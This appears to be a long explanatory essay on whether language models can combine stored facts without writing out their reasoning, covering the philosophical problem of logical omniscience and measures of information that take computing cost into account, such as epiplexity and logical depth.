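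Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra does this. One possibility is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers more than once before producing a word. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs text through its 22 layers twice, doing 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues) describes a model that can repeat a block of layers as many times as the user chooses while it answers.

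Looping would solve the problem of a fact stored too early. If the first trip through the layers identifies Bulgakov, the second can look up his birthplace in layer 10 without the model writing down the name. Subramani considers this explanation more likely after the tests. A press report said that Astra uses looping, and Raschka thinks it probable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Its chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in its current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4, which could also mean twice as many ordinary layers.

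### Facts that no single document states

The facts in these tests are well known, and most appear many times in pretraining data. Facts learned only through fine-tuning are harder for a model to combine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using invented facts and questions of the same form as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The models, which included GPT-4o, recalled each fact perfectly but answered the combined questions at chance level without a chain of thought. They could answer without one when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

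In another kind of experiment, models did infer something that no training document stated. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Without a chain of thought, the fine-tuned model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated hidden facts.

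The two results are consistent if the inferences happen at different times. Every distance in the training data is easier to predict if the network treats the code number as another name for Paris, so each adjustment of the weights moves the code number's meaning toward Paris. By the time someone asks which city the number stands for, the answer is already stored. Connecting Balesni and colleagues' invented facts would not improve the network's predictions, because it can predict each one perfectly without the other. On this reading, training can carry out an inference in advance if the inference helps predict the text. Otherwise, the inference has to be made when someone asks the question.

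Writing out the reasoning makes the second kind of inference possible. Besides the reversed names, Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts such as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and tested it on conclusions such as "dogs are warm-blooded". After training to reason about what it had learned, the model did about as well on these syllogisms as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a separate set of facts on which it had never practised reasoning. Training on extra documents that spelled out the conclusions helped with the facts those documents covered, but worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the separate set.

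### Short to check and long to find

In all these experiments, researchers give the model the question. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a case in which nobody had asked the question. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks, often in the cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers narrow and the fingers turn white. One set of medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Another set reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no published suggestion that fish oil might help with Raynaud's.

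The inference has two steps, and a doctor who saw both sets of papers could have made it in a minute. The papers gave good reason to test fish oil but did not show whether it works, since a treatment can thin the blood without relieving the symptoms. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

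The length of a derivation doesn't determine how hard it is to find. Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 900 single-digit multiplications, but the method specifies each one, so no search is needed. Swanson's inference takes only two steps, but nothing in a paper about fish oil would lead a reader to Raynaud's disease rather than to thousands of other conditions.

Ten million facts form about 5 × 10^13 possible pairs. A system that checked a million pairs every second would need about a year and seven months to search them all. The same facts form about 1.7 × 10^20 sets of three, which would take about five million years to search at the same rate.

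Few searches need to compare every pair of facts. Someone who starts with Raynaud's disease already has one half of the pair and at most ten million candidates for the other. Even without a starting question, a searcher could compare only facts that share a term, such as "blood viscosity". If each fact links two terms and each term occurs in a hundred facts, about 10^9 pairs share a term, 50,000 times fewer than the total. Most would still be useless or already familiar, and the search would miss connections between papers that use different words for the same thing.

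Whether Swanson's hypothesis counts as a short inference or as new computation therefore depends on the question. A model that has stored both sets of facts needs only a short inference to answer "Could fish oil help people with Raynaud's disease?" It needs to search through a manageable number of candidates to answer "What untried treatment might help people with Raynaud's disease?" The search is enormous if the model is asked only to find something useful that the medical literature implies and nobody has noticed. The conclusion and the facts behind it are the same in all three cases, but a more specific question leaves less to search.

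This blurs the earlier distinction between a short inference and new computation, which counted only the steps in the derivation. The number of alternatives that someone has to reject before finding those steps also matters. Users who prompt a model with a promising pair of facts have already done most of the search, so the model's quick answer does not show that it would have found the pair on its own.

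### Combining facts at random

If a model has stored many facts whose useful connections it hasn't noticed, one option is to have it search for them. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a background loop that draws two concepts at random from a store, asks one model to find a non-obvious connection between them, and asks a second model to rate the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store, where they can be paired with other concepts. Gwern suggests that human minds do something similar when idle, which would explain why a pun or a forgotten name comes to mind hours later.

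Gwern argues that combining facts two at a time may be enough. A useful combination of three facts can come from joining a stored pair to a third fact, provided at least one of the three possible pairs looked interesting by itself. The supply of pairs also does not run out quickly, since adding one idea to a store of ten million creates ten million new pairs to try.

The proposal requires extra computation, which Gwern calls the "daydreaming tax". Gwern guesses, from the human example, that background thinking might take up to 20 times as much computation as the work a user requested, and doubts that many users would pay for that in return for an occasional insight. Searching only within the user's own subject would take less computation, but it might miss the distant connections the method is meant to find. A billion random pairs would cover only one in 50,000 of the possible pairs among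 ten million facts, so the chance of finding any particular pair, such as fish oil and Raynaud's, would be tiny. The method could still be worthwhile if useful pairs are common, but nobody knows how common they are.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, ran into a more basic problem when he tried to build such a system. Models did poorly when he gave them two random ideas and asked for connections. He used 2025 models such as o3 and GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better. Gwern's essay also set out to explain why language models had made no major breakthrough, and they have since made some. But the best-known ones, the new proofs in mathematics, answered questions that people had already posed, so they are not evidence that random pairing works.

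The loop depends most on the second model, the judge. Gwern relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one, but acknowledges that the search could also turn up ideas that merely fool the judge. Even a very good judge is not enough at this scale, because if it wrongly approved one worthless pair in a million, a search of all 5 × 10^13 pairs would return about 50 million worthless suggestions along with any real ones. The suggestions then need checking, which can be done with a proof-checker for a proof but takes a clinical trial for a treatment like Swanson's.

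## Why having the premises is not having the conclusions

Suppose a language model's training text ends in 1990 and the model has stored the usual axioms of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, follows from those axioms. That does not mean the model's stored knowledge includes the theorem, or that a user only has to find the right way to ask for it. The first proof did not exist until 1994, when the mathematician Andrew Wiles completed it after eight years of work.

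The argument is that the model knows the theorem because the theorem follows from what the model knows. This assumes that whoever knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them. Logicians call this assumption closure of knowledge under logical consequence, and they call a reasoner with such knowledge logically omniscient. Without it, the model could know the premises and still not know the theorem.

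Alan Turing blamed the same principle for the view that machines can never surprise anyone. In a passage that Aaronson quotes at the start of his essay, Turing described it as the assumption that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously". Turing thought the assumption was useful in many circumstances, but false.

### Where the principle comes from

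Hardly anyone would accept the principle if asked about it directly, but it follows from a reasonable-looking definition of knowledge. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described what people know in terms of the possibilities that their information leaves open, which he called possible worlds. The book became the foundation of modern epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief.

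The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

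The general definition is:

w ⊨ Kφ if and only if w′ ⊨ φ for every world w′ such that w R w′

"w ⊨ φ" means that the statement φ is true in world w, "Kφ" means that Zoe knows φ, and "w R w′" means that if Zoe were in w, her information would not rule out w′. Zoe knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world her information does not rule out.

Now suppose that Zoe knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Every world she can't rule out makes both statements true. No world can make both of them true and ψ false, because that is what "implies" excludes. So ψ is true in every world she can't rule out, and by the definition she knows ψ:

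(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

Logical truths hold in every possible world, so Zoe also knows all of them, whatever her evidence. "If these axioms hold, then this theorem holds" is a logical truth whenever the theorem follows from the axioms. Zoe therefore knows that the axioms imply the theorem without having studied any mathematics, and if she also knows the axioms, she knows the theorem. The definition does not include time or effort, so it treats a two-line proof and a 17-million-line proof alike.

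### Keeping the principle as an idealisation

Some logicians accept the result but deny that it is about real people. They take K to describe an ideal reasoner, or whatever is implicit in a person's information. This reading is often harmless. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, note that the standard logic has been useful in computer security, distributed computing and game theory.

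But in some of the same fields, assuming logical omniscience removes the thing under study. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the factors of every large number, so it could read any message whose cipher relies on factoring being hard. Halpern and Pucella give this as a case where the logic has to describe an adversary with limited computing power.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as certain of every logical truth, including the solution, so it implies that he gains nothing by looking.

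The idealisation makes the argument about the 1990 model valid. If "knows" means "has information that implies", then the model knew Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. But this only means that the model's information determined the answer, which nobody disputed. It gives no reason to expect the model to produce a proof.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to keep the possible-worlds account of belief while avoiding its absurd results. Mathematics was especially difficult because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem therefore pick out the same set of worlds, so on this account anyone who believes one believes the other.

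Stalnaker first proposed that the ignorance is about language: people don't know that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* gives an everyday parallel. Someone walking around in a T-shirt knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. He knows the fact about the weather but not that the Fahrenheit phrase describes it.

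Stalnaker himself saw that this was not enough. A logic student can know that each axiom sentence expresses a truth and that each rule of inference leads only from truths to truths. Together these entail that every theorem sentence expresses a truth. If her knowledge is closed under entailment, she knows this of every theorem sentence, so the problem of omniscience arises again for knowledge about sentences.

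Stalnaker divided the mind into compartments, each with its own set of possible worlds and each guiding behaviour in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed the contradiction, because the first two beliefs guided him on different occasions and he never used them together.

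Elga and Rayo built this idea into a theory of decisions, using the access tables that also describe Jack and his neighbour. Their reason for needing more than one set of beliefs is a short piece of arithmetic. A sensible person is never more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Suppose a theory requires the same for every obvious step, so that a person's confidence never falls between a statement and an obvious consequence of it. Let A₁, A₂, and so on to Aₙ be a chain of statements in which each obviously implies the next. If q is the person's confidence, then

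q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however long the chain is. A theory that requires one set of beliefs to respect every obvious step also requires it to respect every long proof.

Elga and Rayo answer by spreading the obvious steps over the rows of the table. A competent reasoner has each step available in some condition, typically when she has the relevant sentences in mind, but never all of them at once. They apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, whose system contained a contradiction that he didn't notice until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. The step that exposed the contradiction was obvious once Frege had the right instance of his axiom in front of him.

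Reasoning, on this account, means moving attention from one part of a problem to the next. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, an associate of Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Watson at first thinks the sentence might well be true. Then he looks at the left half, "sunny and not windy, or sunny", which is true exactly when it is sunny. The right half requires that it is windy but not both sunny and windy, so it is true exactly when it is windy and not sunny. The whole sentence therefore requires it to be both sunny and not sunny, so Watson declines the bet. Each step gives him a small piece of logical information, which he keeps for later steps.

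### Two obvious steps and a third

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that each compartment still contains far too much knowledge. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in the journal *Manuscrito*, explains their objection using three sentences, s1, s2 and s3. A person can see that s1 entails s2 and that s2 entails s3, but she has not noticed that s1 entails s3. The objection is that no compartment can represent her.

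1. Suppose that in some situation she has both of the obvious entailments in mind. If someone asks her about either one, she answers correctly.
2. Her beliefs in that situation leave open a certain set of possible worlds. Because she has the entailment from s1 to s2, s2 is true in every open world where s1 is true.
3. Because she also has the entailment from s2 to s3, s3 is true in every open world where s2 is true.
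4. Take any open world where s1 is true. By step 2, s2 is true there, and by step 3, so is s3.
5. So her beliefs in that situation already include the information that s1 entails s3, and the theory predicts that she will act on it.

Many people would notice the conclusion when there are only three sentences, but the same reasoning works for a chain of any length. If one compartment includes each step from s1 to s1000, it also includes the step directly from s1 to s1000, which could be a hard theorem. Bjerring and Tang prove in general that a compartment that includes some premises and the relevant rules of inference includes everything those rules can derive from those premises.

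A theory could avoid omniscience by making the compartments so small that no situation brings together two premises and a rule. Bjerring and Tang reply that a person with such compartments could believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without concluding that it has many fountains. She would then lack ordinary competence as well as omniscience. People do sometimes know a rule in general but fail to recognise an instance of it when the formulas are complicated. A defender might appeal to this, but the person in the example understands every sentence, so it is hard to see why she would miss the instance.

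Elga and Rayo could also reply that the next conclusion is not yet at the front of the reasoner's mind. Bjerring and Tang answer with sentences that grow only slightly, from "s1 and s2" to "s2, and s1 and s2". Someone who is attending to s1, s2 and the rule for "and" is already attending to all the parts of the longer sentence. This answer is convincing for one more step but less so for a thousand, because human attention runs out. But if Elga and Rayo rely on that limit, then it explains the failure, and the compartments explain little.

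Compartments also fit mathematics poorly. Zeynep Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, observes that people don't stop knowing the rules of chess while they play, or the axioms while they try to prove a theorem. They can use all the premises together and still lack the conclusion. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, she keeps Stalnaker's idea that mathematical ignorance concerns what sentences express, and combines it with a computational model of knowledge.

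### The parity machine

Stalnaker imagined a simple machine that illustrates the difference between information that lies in separate places and information that nobody has worked out. The machine takes in two whole numbers. Part A detects whether the first is odd or even, and part B does the same for the second. The two parts are not connected.

Suppose the numbers are 1571 and 1591. A registers "odd" and B registers "odd", so the sum must be even. But nothing the machine does depends on whether the sum is odd or even, because no part receives both results. Stalnaker then adds part C, which takes the outputs of A and B and gives one signal if they match and another if they differ. Two odd numbers or two even numbers have an even sum, and one of each has an odd sum, so C's signal depends on whether the sum is odd or even. The machine can now act on information it already had, without receiving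 any new information about the numbers.

Compartments don't seem to fully explain this case, even though half of the information was in A and half in B. Stalnaker points out that the machine also has the information whether each number is prime. Part B contains the whole number 1591, which is 37 × 43. Connecting B to another part would not help unless that part could factor numbers, because B already has the information and the machine lacks the computation that would turn it into "composite".

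*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further than Stalnaker's remark and argues that limits on processing explain all such failures, including those that philosophers had attributed to compartments. It describes a second machine, which receives two logical formulas and has a fixed amount of time to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. The machine reports an entailment if it succeeds and stops without an answer if time runs out. It can report that s1 entails s2 and that s2 entails s3, but run out of time before finding that s1 entails s3. It then behaves like the person in Bjerring and Tang's example. The explanation needs no set of possible worlds that guides the machine's behaviour, so even the first of the five steps above does not apply.

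It is odd to say that either machine has information about a mathematical truth. On a standard definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, information rules out possibilities. If eight employees draw straws for an unpleasant job, the short straw rules out seven of them. But 1571 + 1591 could not have been odd, so there is no possibility to rule out. The article's solution is that the machine has information about its own state, namely that the two numbers now inside it have an even sum. This could have been false, because someone could have entered 1572 instead of 1571.

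The two machines also fail in different ways. The machine without part C will never track the parity of a sum, however long it runs, whereas the entailment machine would succeed on s1 and s3 if it had more time. A language model can fail in either way. A chain of thought can serve as part C when the model is asked where the author of *The Master and Margarita* was born. The obstacle to factoring a long number is the amount of computation.

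The article describes its approach as unfinished. The approach can explain a failure once someone has described how the system works, which is easy for an imaginary machine and hard for a brain. It also has no general rule for inferring what a system believes from what the system can do in various conditions.

### Worlds where logic fails

If people know whatever holds in every world they can't rule out, and logical truths hold in every world, then people know every logical truth. Other philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding impossible worlds, where logical truths can fail. In such a world, the axioms might be true and Fermat's Last Theorem false. Someone who can't rule that world out doesn't know the theorem.

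Schwarz doubts that this describes what goes wrong. He calls himself a poor chess player and imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves, even though he knows the rules and can see the board. If his mistake is to take an impossible situation seriously, he asks which situation that would be. It might be one where the opponent's bishop can't make a move that he knows it can make, or one where that move is not a threat. Neither matches anything he was thinking.

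Halpern and Pucella raise a more formal difficulty. An impossible world obeys no laws of logic, so the modeler lists the sentences that are true there. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is a model of this type in which a person knows exactly those sentences. She could know that it is raining and windy without knowing that it is raining. No general principle about knowledge holds in all these models, because for each principle someone can write a list that violates it. A few principles do hold if she must leave open at least one world that obeys logic. For example, she then cannot know both a statement and its negation. But the approach can describe any pattern of knowledge, so it can't explain why people have the pattern they do.

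The same theorem is a problem for two other approaches. In the first, a person knows a statement if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she can't rule out. This explains why someone who has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't know it. But Wiles had been aware of the theorem since he was ten, and it is true in every possible world, so he would have known it as a schoolboy. A logician can avoid this by leaving the theorem off the list of things Wiles was aware of, but then the list no longer records awareness. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) adds a related condition by giving each sentence a topic as well as a set of worlds, so that a person's knowledge need not extend to consequences about something new. However, Fermat's Last Theorem and the axioms of arithmetic are both about whole numbers, addition and multiplication,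 so this condition doesn't explain how someone can know the axioms without knowing the theorem.

Algorithmic knowledge comes closer to addressing the difficulty. This approach gives each person a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any statement, and she knows a statement if the procedure returns "Yes". A procedure could return "?" for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 and "Yes" in 1995. But another procedure could check every string of up to a billion symbols to see whether it is a proof. It would eventually finish, and it would return "Yes" for every theorem with a proof within that length. Nobody could ever run it, so the definition needs a limit on how much computation the procedure may do.

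### Knowing as having an efficient way to answer

Aaronson notes that people who ask "Do you know Spanish?" or "Do you know the rules of bridge?" are asking whether someone has a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time. A four-year-old who has never heard of the commutative law understands that reshuffling a stack of books won't make it taller, and she has a method that works for any stack.

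Aaronson tests the idea on prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also describes exactly one prime, and a program could in principle find it, yet nobody would say this larger prime was known. His explanation is that we have a quick method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no known quick method that provably finds the second.

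Closure causes far fewer problems when it covers only efficient methods. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed some basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and rules for combining them. Everything the rules can build can be computed in polynomial time, the standard definition of "efficient" in complexity theory. A person could combine these methods perfectly and still be ignorant of most mathematics. For example, she would not know how to factor large numbers if no efficient method exists.

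Aaronson raises the main objections himself. Someone may have a method without realising what problem it solves, so the theory still needs an account of what people know about their methods. It is also unclear which family of questions a single question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if it counts as a question about large numbers, but very easy for anyone who notices that the number ends in zero. The theory also describes how work grows as questions get larger, but many questions have only one size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board counts as efficient because it takes a fixed number of steps, although no computer could finish them.

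Fermat's Last Theorem is also a single question, which makes the last objection severe. A program that prints "true" answers it instantly, and anyone could have written that program in 1637, when Fermat stated the theorem. But until 1994, nobody had a reason to trust that program over one that prints "false". Knowing a theorem therefore requires a proof or some other ground for confidence, not just an efficient way to give the answer. Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. He regards large families of questions as a limiting case that complexity theory does handle, and as a possible starting point for work on the general case.

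### Whether the answer was there all along

Schwarz thinks that failures like his chess blunder are matters of "access, not ignorance". In his second example, he explains to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b has the value 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and both parts are divisible by 3. The explanation only made explicit what his daughter already knew, and he says that at no point could she have replied that she hadn't known what he was telling her.

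The chess explanation works the same way. The opponent can make a bishop move that leaves only two replies, and each allows checkmate. Schwarz already knew that each of these moves was legal, but he had not put them together. He adds that compartments don't fit such cases well, because a typical player can combine two or three such facts but not seven or eight.

Accepting each step of an explanation immediately doesn't show that the listener knew the conclusion all along. It seems to in examples of this size, where the whole explanation takes a minute, but the same test would count far too much as known. A patient reader would also accept every line of a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a familiar rule. An explanation of the value of the opening position in chess would consist of roughly 10^60 remarks like "the bishop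 can move here". Every determined answer would count as known, which would bring back the principle that knowledge is closed under logical consequence.

Schwarz could accept this, because he allows that access can fail for many reasons, including when information is too hard to convert from one form to another. But then "access" covers cases that have little in common. Jack needs someone to ask him about Beatrice Ogden by name, the chess player needs another minute, and Wiles needed eight years.

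His proof involved both sorts of difficulty. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture linking elliptic curves and modular forms, two apparently unrelated kinds of mathematical object. Wiles set out to prove enough of that conjecture to imply the theorem. Reminding him of things he knew would not have saved him the work, because the intermediate results he needed were not in his memory or in any library. He had to prove each one before he could use it in the next.

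Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but it turned out to have a gap. He spent more than a year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, close to giving up, he was examining why his method failed when he saw that it was what he needed to rescue a different approach, which he had abandoned about three years earlier. He already knew both approaches, so this last step resembles Schwarz's examples, but he could take it only because of years of earlier results. Wiles also could not tell during that year whether the gap could be repaired, whereas Jack, puzzling over apartment 23-H, is sure that he knows the name.

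## How the cost of computation limits what data can teach

Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem without making any new observations, and the standard theory of information can't account for what he added. That theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948, treats information as the ruling out of possibilities, as Dretske's definition does. Under a rule called the data processing inequality, processing a message can't rule out more possibilities than the message itself does. If a photograph of a licence plate is so blurred that four numbers fit it equally well, no software can recover the right one from the photograph.

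AlphaZero looks like an exception. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that the program had played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played a thousand games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. Its only inputs were the rules of chess, a learning algorithm and random numbers. The rules fit on a page and, because they are fixed, carry no information by Shannon's measure. The random numbers had nothing to do with chess.

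Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, is another standard measure and gives much the same result. A program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce the trained network's millions of weights, so the network is hardly more complex than the rules. Finzi and colleagues call the conclusion that AlphaZero learned almost nothing "clearly missing the mark".

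Neither measure includes computing time. The short program has to repeat nine hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips before it can choose a move, so it is useless to a player who must move within a minute.

### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues measure information for an observer who can run a program for at most T steps. Their definition uses a two-part description of data. Suppose Ada wants to send Ben the results of a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Using one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. Ada could instead send a short program that gives heads a probability of 90%, followed by the results in a code that uses fewer bits for more likely outcomes. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in this code, so the average here is 0.47 bits per toss. If the program takes 30 bits, the whole message takes about 500.

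For a source of data X, consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and finishes within T steps. Let P* be the one that makes this total smallest:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The two parts of the best description are

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

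Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can find within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is everything that still looks like noise. For Ada's coin, the epiplexity is about 30 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 470 bits. A fair coin has almost no epiplexity, because no program shortens the list of results. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. Epiplexity is high when a long program makes the data so much easier to predict that it saves more bits than its own length.

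The limit T determines what counts as structure. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, with simple rules that set each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. An observer with unlimited time needs to know only these rules, which it can apply cell by cell. With less time, it helps to learn that certain clusters of cells move across the grid as units, and how they behave when they meet, even though the rules describe only individual cells.

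In chess, the shortest program that predicts perfect moves, given unlimited time, is the rules plus an exhaustive search. With one second per move, that program is too slow. A program that is fast enough has to contain knowledge about pawns and king safety, which takes many more bits. AlphaZero computed that knowledge in advance, during training.

Nobody can search through all programs to find P*, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks, for example by adding up how far a network's prediction error is above its final level over the course of training. They prove only that, for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, a very slow rate, and the proof assumes that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also caution that data with high epiplexity may teach a model nothing useful for a particular task.

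### A million bits from a short seed

Cryptography provides the clearest case of answers that are determined but that data cannot teach. A pseudorandom generator is a program G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. By definition, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the longer string from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage ε. Suppose the seed has k = 256 bits and the output has n = 1,000,000.

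The seed fixes every bit of the output, so its Shannon entropy is only 256 bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c

S(output) ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant. The theorem is about what happens as seeds get longer, so exact figures are only an illustration, but the observer here sees close to a million bits of noise and almost nothing to learn. The lower limit on the noise can be derived in four steps.

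1. Take any efficient program P that assigns probabilities to strings. It saves b bits on a string if it encodes the string in n − b bits or fewer, which requires giving it a probability of at least 2^(b−n).
2. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−b) strings can have one that high. There are 2^n strings, so P saves b bits on a truly random string with a chance of at most 2^(−b).
3. Checking whether P saves b bits is itself an efficient test. The generator's output passes every such test, so the chance of saving b bits on it is at most 2^(−b) + ε.
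4. Adding this up over every possible saving, from 0 to n bits, gives an average saving below 2 + nε.

A model could therefore train on the first 900,000 bits and do no better than guessing on the rest. Those 900,000 bits and the code of G almost certainly determine the remaining 100,000, and anyone could in principle find them by trying every seed until one fits, but there are about 10^77 seeds, too many to test. If the seed had only 20 bits, there would be about a million, and a laptop could test them all. Someone with a laptop could then reduce the million-bit output to its 20-bit seed, while the output would still look random to someone working with pencil and paper.

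### Decrypting a message and predicting the moon

Yilun Xu and colleagues had proposed a related measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a set V of prediction methods that an observer can run, and define the usable information that X gives about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the average number of bits the best method in V needs to encode Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average when it can see X.

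Suppose someone encrypts one of 256 equally likely replies with a public-key cipher that mixes random padding into the message. An eavesdropper has the key and the encrypted reply, so by Shannon's measure she has all 8 bits. If the cipher is good, no method she can run predicts the reply better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. (Without the padding, she could encrypt all 256 replies and see which one matches.) If a friend with a vast computer factored the public key and decrypted the reply for her, the usable information would rise to 8 bits, even though the key and the encrypted reply already determined the answer.

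Xu and colleagues don't count the length of the prediction method, so their measure describes how far data helps with one question. Epiplexity describes how much a learner would have to store. Neither measures how much computation went into producing the data, which the physicist Charles Bennett tried to measure in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). The logical depth of an object is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description, or from one a few bits longer. Allowing the extra bits keeps a slow program from determining the depth when a slightly longer one is much faster. Bennett's example is an almanac that lists the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. A long list of coin tosses contains a lot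 of information but has no depth, because its shortest description is the list itself.

Depth measures the computation needed to produce an object from its short description, not the computation needed to find that description. The million pseudorandom bits are therefore shallow, even though nobody can predict them, because G produces them quickly from the seed. A long proof of a short theorem can be very deep, because a short program can produce it only by trying strings of symbols one after another until it finds a valid proof.

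Bennett also proved that no fast process is likely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. For language models, this means depth must come from long computation. That computation can happen while the model trains or answers, or people can have done it over the centuries and written down the results.

### Factoring a 200-digit number

The choice of factoring method matters far more for longer numbers than it did for 1591. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Reversing this by trial division would mean working through about 4 × 10^97 primes with up to 100 digits. At 10^18 divisions a second, that would take around 10^62 times the present age of the universe.

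In 2005 Jens Franke and colleagues in Germany factored RSA-200, a 200-digit product of two 100-digit primes, using the equivalent of about 75 years' work by a single processor of the time. They used the number field sieve, which looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. This generalises the shortcut of factoring 1591 by writing it as 40² − 3². The same idea can be used to factor 1649 by hand.

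- 41² = 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1649.
- 43² = 1849, which leaves 200.
- Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 = 1763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 1649 therefore divides 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194.
- 34 shares the factor 17 with 1649, and 194 shares 97, so 1649 = 17 × 97.

For a large number, thousands of machines can collect useful remainders at the same time, and a final calculation picks out a set whose product is a square. The standard estimate of the work for a number N, leaving out smaller terms, is

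exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This comes to about 4 × 10^21 steps for a 200-digit number. The table uses the same formula to compare RSA-200 with larger numbers of the same type.

| Number | Digits | Bits | Publicly factored | Estimated work, with RSA-200 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 2005 | 1 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 2020 | 170 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | September 2026 | 440 |
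| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | September 2026 | 1,100 |
| RSA-2048 | 617 | 2,048 | No | 4 × 10^13 |

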